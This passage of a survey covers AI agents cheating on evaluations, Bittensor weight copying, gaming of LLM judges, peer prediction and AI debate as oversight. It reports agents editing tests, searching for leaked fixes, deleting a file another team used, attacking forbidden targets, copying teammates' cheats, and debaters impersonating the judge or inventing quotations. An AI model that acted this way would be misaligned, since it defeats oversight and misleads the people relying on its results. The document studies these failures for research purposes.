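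| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a past bug in real software | Read a later version that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | The same | Disabled a check or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Attack a server through a specific flaw | Crashed the server by other means | 4.8% |

These averages combine models with very different rates. Five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench tasks once, and CAISI traced all five cases of disabled checks or test-specific code to o4-mini. That model's rate was therefore 1 percent, five times the average. On CVE-Bench, the rate depended more on the task than on the model, because several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks.

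Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI examined on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess succeeded. Models also edited the tests on SWE-bench, but this had no effect because the grading software restores the original tests before running them. The low rates in the table therefore partly reflect how well the benchmarks blocked cheating. A model that tried just as often on a less protected benchmark would have a higher rate.

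CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline. It also suggests adding hidden tests that check different values from the ones the agent can see, which should expose stored answers. However, hidden tests may add little if a model already reviews the work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting cheating on programming problems. A model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

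### Newer models

CAISI's transcripts came from models such as o3 and GPT-5, which are no longer current. Several groups tested newer ones in 2026.

Britain's AISI had a language model review runs of its hacking tests for attempted cheating, with 475 runs per model according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 tasks from a hacking benchmark and audited every transcript. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures cheating on ordinary tasks. In one of them, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

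| Source | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, on Cybench | Runs passed by cheating | 0.3% |
| AISI | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%; GPT-5.4: 14.1% |
| Kouremetis | Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% |
| Gray Swan | Runs in which the agent cheated | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |

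Kouremetis compares the 37.1 percent with CAISI's 0.3 percent, but the 37.1 percent is a share of passes and CAISI's figure is a share of all runs. In Kouremetis's test, models passed 41.5 percent of runs and solved 26.1 percent without cheating, so they passed by cheating in 15.4 percent of all runs, still about fifty times CAISI's rate. Newer models may cheat more successfully, and auditing every transcript may catch more cheating.

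The models' measured tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test system, so counting only web searches would have overstated the improvement.

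Low rates on ordinary tasks may not carry over to other work. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of Gray Swan's best performer, attacked forbidden targets more often than older OpenAI models did. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity. In AISI's earlier tests, more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, and AISI thinks training methods explain much of the difference between models.

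Cheating can make a measurement almost useless even when the evaluator catches it. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human before the model's success rate falls to half. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. The range was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks were left with no data. METR had to rely on other evidence to judge what the model could do.

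In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 difficult repairs in an environment with no internet access and no trace of the official fixes. Nearly every model searched for the fix anyway, mostly on the hardest problems and usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui argues that models learned this in training environments that leaked answers. The results are consistent with that explanation, but Gui didn't train any models to test it. Gui also defines cheating broadly enough to include listing the software installed on the machine, which an engineer might do for innocent reasons.

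*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes whose use a program can detect, so identifying cheating doesn't depend on a human or AI judge.

Agents also copy each other's cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that shared a record of their submissions. When the record was empty, 33 percent cheated in the first round. These agents had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and some may have taken that as permission. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated afterwards. Operators who reject a cheat but leave it visible to other agents may therefore be teaching those agents to cheat.

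### Bittensor and the copied score

Bittensor is a network that pays for machine-learning work in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. It consists of separate markets called subnets, each with its own task, such as answering prompts or storing files. Participants called miners do the work, and validators score it. When Lui and Sun (2025) wrote *Bittensor Protocol*, miners and validators each received 41 percent of new tokens, and subnet creators received the other 18 percent.

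Anyone can join, so the network can't assume that validators are honest. It weights each validator's scores by stake, the amount of TAO that the validator and its backers have locked up. It then finds the stake-weighted median, reduces scores that are too far from it, and pays validators more the closer their scores are to it.

Suppose three validators hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of the stake. The first two score a miner at 0.6, and the third, a friend of the miner, gives it 0.9. The stake-weighted median is 0.6, so the network cuts back the friend's score. Now suppose the second and third validators stop testing miners and just repeat last round's median. If the miner's work gets worse and deserves only 0.2, the first validator reports 0.2 and the other two report 0.6. They hold 60 percent of the stake, so the median stays at 0.6. The miner keeps its pay, and the first validator loses money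 for disagreeing, even though it was the only one that tested the miner.

This is called weight copying because Bittensor calls its scores weights. It is a weakness of paying people for agreeing with one another, which is a simple form of peer prediction.

### The validator's choice

Validators have a reason to copy because checking costs money. Suppose that checking a submission costs a validator 2, that 1 percent of submissions are bad, and that approving a bad one costs the validator 50. Approving everything without checking then costs an average of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 per submission. This is 1.5 less than the cost of checking, so an unmonitored validator skips the check.

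Checking is worthwhile only when more than 4 percent of submissions are bad. Miners who notice that nobody is checking may well let the share of bad submissions rise to about that level.

The operator can change the sum by planting submissions that it knows are bad and charging validators the same 50 for approving them.

| Planted share of submissions | Total share that is bad | Average loss from skipping | Cost of checking |
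|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2% | 2.98% | 1.49 | 2 |
| 4% | 4.96% | 2.48 | 2 |

Checking becomes the better choice once the operator plants slightly more than 3 percent. This assumes that someone eventually discovers every bad submission a validator approves. If nobody ever discovers the ones the operator didn't plant, only the planted ones cost the validator anything, and the operator has to plant more than 4 percent. The planted submissions also have to look real, or validators will check only those. The operator must also penalize validators for rejecting good work, or they can avoid every loss by rejecting everything.

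Surprise checks can keep miners honest in a similar way. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, describe a Bittensor design in which miners train one large model together. Validators pick miners at random and repeat part of their calculations, and the miners don't know when they are being checked. The check works because every miner follows the same procedure, but this also prevents miners from trying to improve it. A validator could still save money by reporting a match without repeating the calculations, unless someone checks the validators too.

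### Stake, performance and reward

Lui and Sun examined records from all 64 active Bittensor subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. They calculated the correlations between stake, performance and reward, where 1 means a perfect positive straight-line relationship and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80–0.95 | 0.50–0.80 |
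| Stake and performance | 0.45–0.65 | About 0 |
| Performance and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10–0.30 |

They conclude that stake drives rewards much more than quality does. For validators, this is largely because the rules give more weight to larger stakes. For miners, some of the correlation may instead come from rewards increasing stake, because a miner that leaves its earned tokens in the network ends up with a larger stake.

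The performance measure is a bigger problem. It rates validators by how closely their scores match the median, so a validator that copies the median does very well. Lui and Sun suggest discouraging weight copying by paying validators more for matching the median, but that would seem to reward copiers too.

Stake was also so concentrated that, in more than half of the subnets, less than 1 percent of wallets held a majority of it. A few owners acting together could therefore have decided the median in those subnets. These figures predate February 2025, when Bittensor changed how it values subnets.

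### The shopping contest

One Bittensor subnet held a contest to build the best AI shopping agent. Validators ran the entries on made-up shopping tasks, and the top agent earned tokens. Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* gives the operator's account of the contest.

Within weeks, agents that didn't shop dominated the leaderboard. They matched each request to a stored product number and scored more than 90 percent. Some gave only the word "Processing" as their reasoning. The first agents to cheat stored the answers in plain text. When the operator began to check for that, some miners disguised the product numbers with simple ciphers, and others planted keywords from the test problems in their agents' instructions. Schilbe doesn't blame the miners, who were pursuing the score they had been asked to maximize.

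The operator responded with several defenses:

- Software scans each entry for disguised answers, planted keywords and code that someone has already submitted.
- Agents first qualify on public problems, then compete in a daily race on problems that nobody has seen. The race score decides who wins.
- Each winner's score raises the bar for the next qualifying round. After a win at 60 percent, for example, the bar is 54 percent.
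- A language model reads each agent's reasoning and lowers the scores of agents whose reasoning looks thin or fake.

The new problems are the most direct defense against the cheat, because stored answers only work on old problems. The problems have to be new every time because the contest is open and each one becomes public once the operator has used it. Schilbe also acknowledges that validators can collude with miners, and a validator who saw the problems early could pass them on.

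Schilbe reports that in the first three races, agents that had done well in qualifying also did well on the new problems. The operator also caught and removed some agents with stored answers, according to Schilbe, who doesn't say how many cheating agents went undetected or how many honest agents lost points.

The reasoning judge is the most questionable defense. Schilbe expects it to catch any cheat that still works on the new problems, but a miner can have an agent write a convincing product comparison to support an answer it got some other way. An agent that finds the right product but explains little loses points, even though the lack of explanation wouldn't matter to a shopper.

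### When a language model settles the outcome

Some proposed mechanisms give a language model much more power than the shopping contest does. Participants submit plans, forecasts or evidence in ordinary language, and the model decides what to do, whether it worked and what everyone earns. This lets participants report things they couldn't express in a bid. It also gives them a way to game the model, because it sets their pay partly by reading text they wrote to get paid.

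If a model sets a participant's payment after reading their report, the participant may earn more by influencing the model than by giving good information. A second-price auction avoids this problem because a bidder's own bid doesn't set the price. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) cites evidence that model judges can be influenced, including a finding that they favor text they recognize as their own.

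Della Penna proposes to separate the decision from the settlement. A report may influence what the operator decides but "must not write its own answer key". In Della Penna's example, a company wants to move an important computer system, and providers submit plans, claims about their skills and predictions. The process has four parts:

1. The operator turns each report into a standard record of claims, assumptions and sources. Persuasive language without support stays visible to people but doesn't count as evidence.
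2. The operator chooses a provider, using everyone's records.
3. It evaluates each provider using evidence from outside that provider's own report, such as hidden tests, logs of the work or a later audit. The result is a label, such as "succeeded" or "failed", which determines the provider's pay.
4. It writes a public explanation based on the decision and the recorded evidence.

In practice, some influence may leak through. Let *L* be the largest difference the label can make to a provider's pay, and let ε measure how far the provider's own report can shift the chances of each label. Let γ be how much more an honest report would earn than the best lie if nothing leaked, and let *D* be the most the provider could gain from the decision itself, such as a commission from a supplier. Della Penna proves that honesty remains the best policy if

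γ > *D* + 2*L*ε.

The leak counts twice because a lie can raise the provider's chance of a good label, and a biased judge can mark down an honest report.

Suppose success pays 100 and failure pays nothing, so *L* is 100, and that γ is 25 and *D* is 10. If a report can shift the chance of success by 5 percentage points, the right side is 10 + 10 = 20, which is below γ, so honesty is safe. At 10 points it is 10 + 20 = 30, which exceeds γ. The operator can fix this by tripling all payments, because γ rises to 75 and the right side only to 10 + 60 = 70, as the participant's outside interests stay at 10. At 15 points, no payment is high enough, because the gain from influencing the judge grows with the payments too, and is 30 for every 25 that honesty earns.

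An operator therefore needs to know how large the leak is. Della Penna argues that when there are many possible labels, testing the judge from outside can't certify that the leak is small. The operator has to build a limit on the leak into the system, for example by adding enough randomness that no single report can change the judge's output much. Settling a random share of cases on outside evidence alone also reduces the leak in proportion to that share.

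Della Penna's results are mathematical, and the leak has yet to be measured in working systems. The separation also does not prevent collusion or false identities. A provider whose label depends partly on other providers' reports can pay one of them for a favorable report or enter the market again under another name.

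## Paying AI models for truth that cannot be checked directly

Della Penna's design bases each payment on evidence from outside the participant's own report. Operators often have no such evidence, for example when they want to know whether an essay's argument is sound. They can then use peer prediction, which pays several raters according to how their reports relate to one another, or they can have AI models argue in front of a weaker judge. Bittensor uses a crude version of peer prediction.

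### Two raters and a pile of essays

Suppose two AI raters read the same essays and report whether each argument is good or bad. Half of the arguments are good, and each rater independently gets 90 percent of them right. The operator doesn't know which are good, so it pays each rater 1 whenever their reports match.

Two honest raters who are each right 90 percent of the time match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time. If one is honest, the other earns more by being honest too, since always answering "good" would match only half the time. But if both always answer "good", they match every time and earn more than honest raters.

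In 2013 the computer scientists Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a correction that subtracts how often one rater's report on one essay matches the other's report on a *different* essay. Raters who always say "good" match on unrelated essays too, so they earn nothing.

| What both raters report | Match on the same essay | Match on different essays | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their honest opinion | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
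| Always "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "Good" if the essay is longer than most | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The correction fails in the last row, where both raters report length instead of quality. Half of the essays are long, and both raters can judge length perfectly, though it is unrelated to the quality of the argument here. If one rater switched back to honest reporting while the other still reported length, the two reports would match half the time, whether they were about the same essay or different ones, so the honest rater would earn 0.

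Raters who report length are in an uninformative equilibrium. Their reports give no information about what the operator asked, and neither rater can gain by changing alone. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes used simulations based on three million peer assessments from online courses to study a similar danger, that raters would coordinate on "low-information signals".

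The operator could check some essays itself, without telling the raters which, and pay for accuracy above chance on those. An honest rater would earn 0.4 on each checked essay, and a rater that reports length would earn 0. But if the operator checks only 5 percent of essays, it has to pay about 24 times as much for each checked essay as for the others before a rater gains by switching to honest reports while its partner keeps reporting length.

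Rewarding truth is harder when models share training, because they can agree on wrong answers without coordinating. Two people would have to discuss length, or stumble on it, before they could both report it, but two copies of one model may both favor long essays from the start. They may also make the same mistakes. Suppose both copies misjudge the same 10 percent of essays. They always match, so they earn 0.50, which is more than raters of equal accuracy earn when their mistakes are independent. If one copy then learns to correct half of its mistakes, it disagrees with the other on 5 percent of essays and its pay falls to 0.45. Training on this payment would teach it to make those mistakes again.

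### People found the uninformative answer

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction on about 2,000 online workers. Each played a child who had received one candy from a house, either an M&M or a gummy bear. M&M's made up 20 percent of the candies at one kind of house and 70 percent at the other. A clown asked all the children which candy they had received and paid them by comparing their claims. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they could see earlier claims.

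In the first version, a player earned $1.50 if they and another player both claimed M&M's, $1.20 if both claimed gummy bears, and $0.10 or $0.30 if they disagreed. Honest groups would have averaged $0.91 a round. Over 20 rounds, the share of groups in which everyone claimed M&M's regardless of what they had received rose from 8 percent to about 46 percent, and only about 5 percent of groups ended up honest.

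The researchers then tried a payment rule under which identical claims from everyone earned only $0.15 each, compared with an average of $0.50 for honesty. Fewer than 2 percent of groups settled on always claiming M&M's, but no group settled on honesty either. Yet when players received a flat $0.90 a round, two thirds of them told the truth throughout. (They also played alone, so the payment wasn't the only difference.)

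*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) defends peer prediction. It points out that reporting a candy takes almost no effort, and that the experimenters told players the payoffs but not that honesty was an equilibrium, which a real surveyor would want to explain. Gao and colleagues limit their warning to tasks where honesty takes about as much effort as strategic behavior. Rating a long essay honestly takes far more effort than checking its length, so peer prediction has more to offer there, but raters also save more effort by coordinating.

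### Scoring answers by what they predict

Written answers rarely match word for word, so paying for agreement doesn't work on them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use prediction instead. Several models, the participants, answer a question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer (the target), first without seeing another participant's answer (the source) and then after seeing it. The source earns

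log Pr(target | source) − log Pr(target),

summed over all targets and experts. A source that raises the target's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 earns log 3, or about 1.10. One that lowers it to 0.1 loses about 0.69. The expert can be much weaker than the participants because it has to predict answers, not judge them. The idea is that a model that understands a tricky problem can help predict where others will go wrong, while a confused model is little help in predicting a good answer.

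The main theorem is that if everyone shares the same beliefs about how the participants' answers are related, it is an equilibrium for everyone to answer honestly, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. Honest participants give the answer they believe, which may be wrong. A second theorem is that approximately the same equilibrium exists without identical beliefs if the pools of participants and experts are large and diverse.

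The essay raters can still earn more by reporting length than by being honest because the theorem assumes that a participant's only private information is its own answer, which rules out other information they could coordinate on, such as essay length. Under the same formula, each of the two raters earns about 0.22 for honesty and 0.69 for reporting length, once the expert has come to expect reports about length.

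Qiu and colleagues tested the score in training. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

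They also tested whether the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Results varied a lot between pairings of expert and participant. An expert with 0.36 billion parameters ranked the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model above its deceptive copy on 80 percent of questions. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert did so for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 44 percent, which is worse than chance.

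The method worked best in subjects where answers are easiest to check by other means. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so less accurate answers tended to score higher.

The theorems cover only a participant who deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues list collusion as an open problem. In a first test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once two of the four participants were deceptive. With the 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers mostly still scored higher, even with three deceivers. These deceivers answered separately, so a group that agreed on one lie might do better.

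The experiment most relevant to shared training used honest and deceptive versions of three models from different developers. Peer prediction still separated the honest versions from the deceptive ones, which suggests that it does more than reward answers for resembling the majority. But none of these experiments gave models much opportunity to discover a shared shortcut. The training pairs came from answers generated in advance, so the model couldn't try new kinds of answer and learn which ones earned high rewards.

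### What a debate needs from its judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI models to debate. In a common version, a model called Alice answers a question, a second model called Bob attacks the answer, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides whether to accept it. One debater's gain is the other's loss. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth, because an opponent can narrow the dispute to a flaw small enough for the judge to check.

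Honesty is Alice's best policy only if the judge, after hearing Bob's best attack, accepts her correct answers more often than her most convincing wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. If Bob learns to make everything sound bad, those rates might fall to 20 and 10 percent. The judge then rejects most correct answers, but Alice still does better by being right. If Alice instead finds a style that raises the acceptance rate of her wrong answers from 30 to 85 percent, while the rate for correct ones stays at 80 percent, she does better by lying.

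Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured when a critic helps, using programming and logic problems and five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Compared with letting the first model argue its case unopposed, debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights correct and incorrect answers equally. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge summarized the objections without checking them. Five pairs can't establish a general rule, but an operator can measure both conditions before relying on a debate.

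### Arguments that are too hard to check

A liar can also hide a false step among so many plausible ones that the opponent knows something is wrong but would need too much work to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, the liar might make a simple claim about arithmetic depend on whether some enormous number is prime.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by limiting how much can depend on any one step. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 90 published papers are sound and support it, and Alice says that 60 do. If the claim is false, at most 45 do, so she must be lying about at least 15 of the 60. Bob doesn't have to know which, because if he picks one of the 60 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a lie. But if there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 are sound and support the claim,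 one lie is enough to change the result, and his chance may be only 1 in 50. Under the protocol, Alice loses if Bob points out that her argument is too sensitive to single errors.

If Bob picks a paper, Alice has to defend her claim about it by breaking it into smaller claims, and so on until the judge can settle one directly. Let ρ be the limit on sensitivity, which is 4 in the first example, and *d* the number of times the debate narrows. A false claim then loses with probability of at least

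1/ρ^*d*.

With ρ at 4 and three levels, each repetition has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so about 190 repetitions would catch it with 95 percent probability. If every claim split into 99 parts, checking them all would take 99³ judgments, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues prove that, with enough repetitions, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, as truthful bidding is in a second-price auction. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats the judge as a black box that only answers questions.

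The guarantee assumes that the judge is always right about the final small claim, so it does not protect against persuasion. It also excludes many ordinary arguments. If any error in a 100-step proof ruins the result, ρ is 100. An honest Alice then has to be able to find a sturdier argument, which may not exist.

A proof that a strategy is best doesn't ensure that models will learn it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on an earlier design, in which a second model estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true. The estimates didn't steadily improve, and the model making the claims barely changed its behavior. Guan and Hou say this doesn't refute the theory. Their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters and often produced steps that had little to do with the original claim, so the experiment is stronger evidence about how hard such a debate is to train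 than about whether honesty would win it.

### Arguments that persuade for the wrong reasons

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read an AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as padding, jargon or fallacies. These styles shifted verdicts toward the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. No single style had a statistically significant effect.

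The experiment probably overstates the danger in two ways. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, and they left the opponent's speeches unchanged when they rewrote the manipulative side. A live opponent could have pointed out the fallacies, which is supposed to be the main advantage of debate.

AI judges also have weaknesses. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 either correct or mistaken beliefs before it judged debates, and debate reinforced both. Accuracy rose by 2 to 8 points for judges with correct beliefs and fell by 5 to 9 points for those with mistaken beliefs.

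*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some evidence that honest debaters have an advantage. But the questions were subjective, so the experiment couldn't show that the more persuasive side was right. A model that sincerely believes something false would also have the same advantage.

### Training models to debate

The strongest evidence that debate can work in training comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. It played both debaters, Alice and Bob, while a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged. Alice's reward was the share of eight verdicts in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers to measure accuracy but not to train the debaters.

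| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak when there was a critic. Without one, Alice's reward kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60 percent of the way through training she did so in almost every answer.

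The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. A limit of 50 to 150 words fixed this, but it made subtle errors harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Telling Bob to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions made little difference, because the reward for winning still taught him to nitpick. With a deliberately weakened judge, he made up quotations from Alice's solution. Giving Alice a rebuttal helped in that case.

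*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer case. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, sometimes after agreeing with it, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The solutions still became more accurate, which can happen when a judge lowers all its scores but still scores correct answers above wrong ones. The main results come from one run per setting.

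Researchers disagree about how much the critic has to learn. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, simulated training by picking the best of many outputs, and found that optimizing the critic as well as the proposer added little. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Picking from a model's existing outputs may miss tricks it would learn in longer training, and so could miss the need for a critic that adapts to them. Gould and colleagues found that extra rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they did not optimize any model to exploit the judge.

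### Training the checker as well

The debate experiments above train the debaters but keep the judge fixed, whereas prover–verifier training trains both the prover and the verifier. The prover learns to write solutions that convince the verifier, and the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In an adversarial version, the developer sometimes rewards the prover for getting a wrong solution accepted, which gives the verifier practice with deceptive arguments. Elasky and colleagues describe 2024 work by Kirchner and others that used prover–verifier games to produce solutions a small verifier could evaluate. They note that the goal was clear reasoning rather than true conclusions.

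Honesty is the prover's winning strategy only if the verifier improves at least as fast as the prover's tricks. The verifier also has to learn from problems with known answers, so its usefulness on other problems depends on whether its skill carries over. A misleading argument can still fool it by being persuasive in a way that did not appear in training.

In a related test, Kenton and colleagues used true answers to train a critic to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the fixed judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change. If so, improving the judge may help more than improving the debaters.

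### The case for debate

Even if every judge is exploitable, a supporter of debate can argue that the usual alternative, the same judge with no opponent, is worse. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, that was the arrangement in which accuracy fell. When a question has no answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training there, so a method that stays near its peak is worth more than the two-point gain suggests. The critic also comes from the same model as the proposer, so as the proposer gets better at hiding errors, the critic may get better at finding them. Li and colleagues add that developers have already used a similar method in large-scale training for mathematics, with one model criticizing a proof and another criticizing the criticism.

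This is a good argument for using debate instead of an unaided judge on problems like the ones researchers have tested, but a weaker one for essays, research plans and moral questions. The training experiments all used tasks with answers that researchers could check, and Kenton and colleagues expect that judges will find it much harder to tell persuasion from sound reasoning where no such answers exist. Even there, a critic that wins on nearly every question, as Bob did before the word limit, is a warning sign, because either nearly all of the answers are wrong or the critic is exploiting the judge.

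## Measuring how exploitable a mechanism is and who exploits it

A critic that wins nearly every debate is a sign of gaming, but operators usually need to know more precisely how much anyone could gain by misreporting and which participants are doing it. A large possible gain doesn't mean that anyone is misreporting, since a badly flawed auction may happen to have honest bidders.

### Regret

Incentive-compatibility regret is the most a participant could gain by misreporting instead of reporting truthfully. Suppose a bidder values an item at 10, the highest rival bid is 7, and bids are in whole cents. In a first-price auction, a truthful bid wins but earns 0, while a bid of 7.01 wins and earns 2.99. No other bid earns more, so the regret is 2.99. In a second-price auction, a truthful bid earns 3 and no other bid earns more, so the regret is 0.

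The figure of 2.99 assumes that the bidder knows the rival's bid. Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019), in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, instead average over what rivals might bid:

regret(*v*) = the maximum over all bids *b* of E[*u*(*b*) − *u*(*v*)],

where *v* is the bidder's true value and *u*(*b*) is the profit from bidding *b*. If the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, the best first-price bid is 5, which wins half the time and earns 2.5 on average. The regret is then 2.5. A bidder who saw each rival bid in advance would gain 5 on average, a larger measure called ex post regret.

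Regret measures how seriously a mechanism violates incentive compatibility, which is itself a yes-or-no property. It is the most a truthful bidder could have gained by bidding differently. Suppose a second-price auction sets its minimum price at half of the highest bid, and the rival bids 4. A truthful bidder with a value of 10 pays the minimum price of 5 but could have paid 4 by bidding 8, so the regret is 1. In a first-price auction, the same bidder would pay 10 but could have won by bidding 4.01, so the regret would be 5.99.

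Unlike the manipulability index, regret does not account for welfare. It describes a mechanism's rules, while calibrated regret describes how participants behave and can help detect collusion. Regret also measures only what a participant can gain by acting alone under one name. The VCG auction has zero regret, even though a bidder who would pay 5 under one name can pay 2 by bidding under two names.

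### Testing hidden auctions from outside

Many online ads pass through a chain of auctions run by different companies, whose code is secret. The chain can reward false bids even if each auction in it is strategyproof. An advertiser sees only whether it won and what it paid, but Feng and colleagues show how it can still estimate its regret:

1. It divides its auctions at random into equal groups.
2. It bids its true value in one group and a different false bid in each of the others.
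3. It compares the average profit in each group.
4. It repeats the test, choosing the false bids that have earned the most so far or that it has tried too rarely to judge.

In this invented example, the advertiser values each ad slot at 10.

| Bid | Auctions won | Average price when it wins | Average profit per auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (truthful) | 60% | 8.00 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 50% | 6.80 | 1.60 |
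| 6 | 30% | 5.50 | 1.35 |

Bidding 8 earns 0.40 more than bidding truthfully, so the estimated regret is 0.40. The same results also show the regret of an advertiser with a value of 8, because the auction's outcome depends only on the bid. That advertiser would earn 0.60 by bidding 8 and 0.75 by bidding 6, so its regret is 0.15. A company that bids for many advertisers can use this method to search for the value with the highest regret.

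The estimate is too low if the advertiser never tries the best false bid. It can be too high because the advertiser picks the best of several noisy averages, which may be the best only by luck. Using more groups tests more bids but leaves fewer auctions in each. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, with 1,024 auctions per round, eight groups worked best for a known value and four for finding the worst case. They didn't try the method on real auctions, and it assumes that conditions stay the same during the test.

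That assumption fails if the seller uses this week's bids to set next week's minimum price. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018) describes how a buyer can test for this by changing its bids and watching later prices, but shows that many obvious experiments give misleading results. One mistake is to add a fixed amount to every bid. Suppose a lone buyer bids 2 on half of the ads and 6 on the rest. The seller's best minimum price is 6, which brings in 3 per ad on average. If the buyer adds 3 to every bid, the bids become 5 and 9, and the best minimum price falls to 5. A buyer looking for an increase would wrongly conclude that the seller wasn't using its bids.

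Another mistake is to change bids in a random half of the auctions. If the seller sets one minimum price for each website, both halves face the same minimum and comparing them shows nothing. The buyer has to raise its bids across all of some websites and leave them unchanged on others, so it needs to know or guess how the seller groups its auctions. With a suitable design, the tests worked on real auction data. But Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues warn in *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* that the effect is harder to detect when the seller's other business rules also constrain the minimum price.

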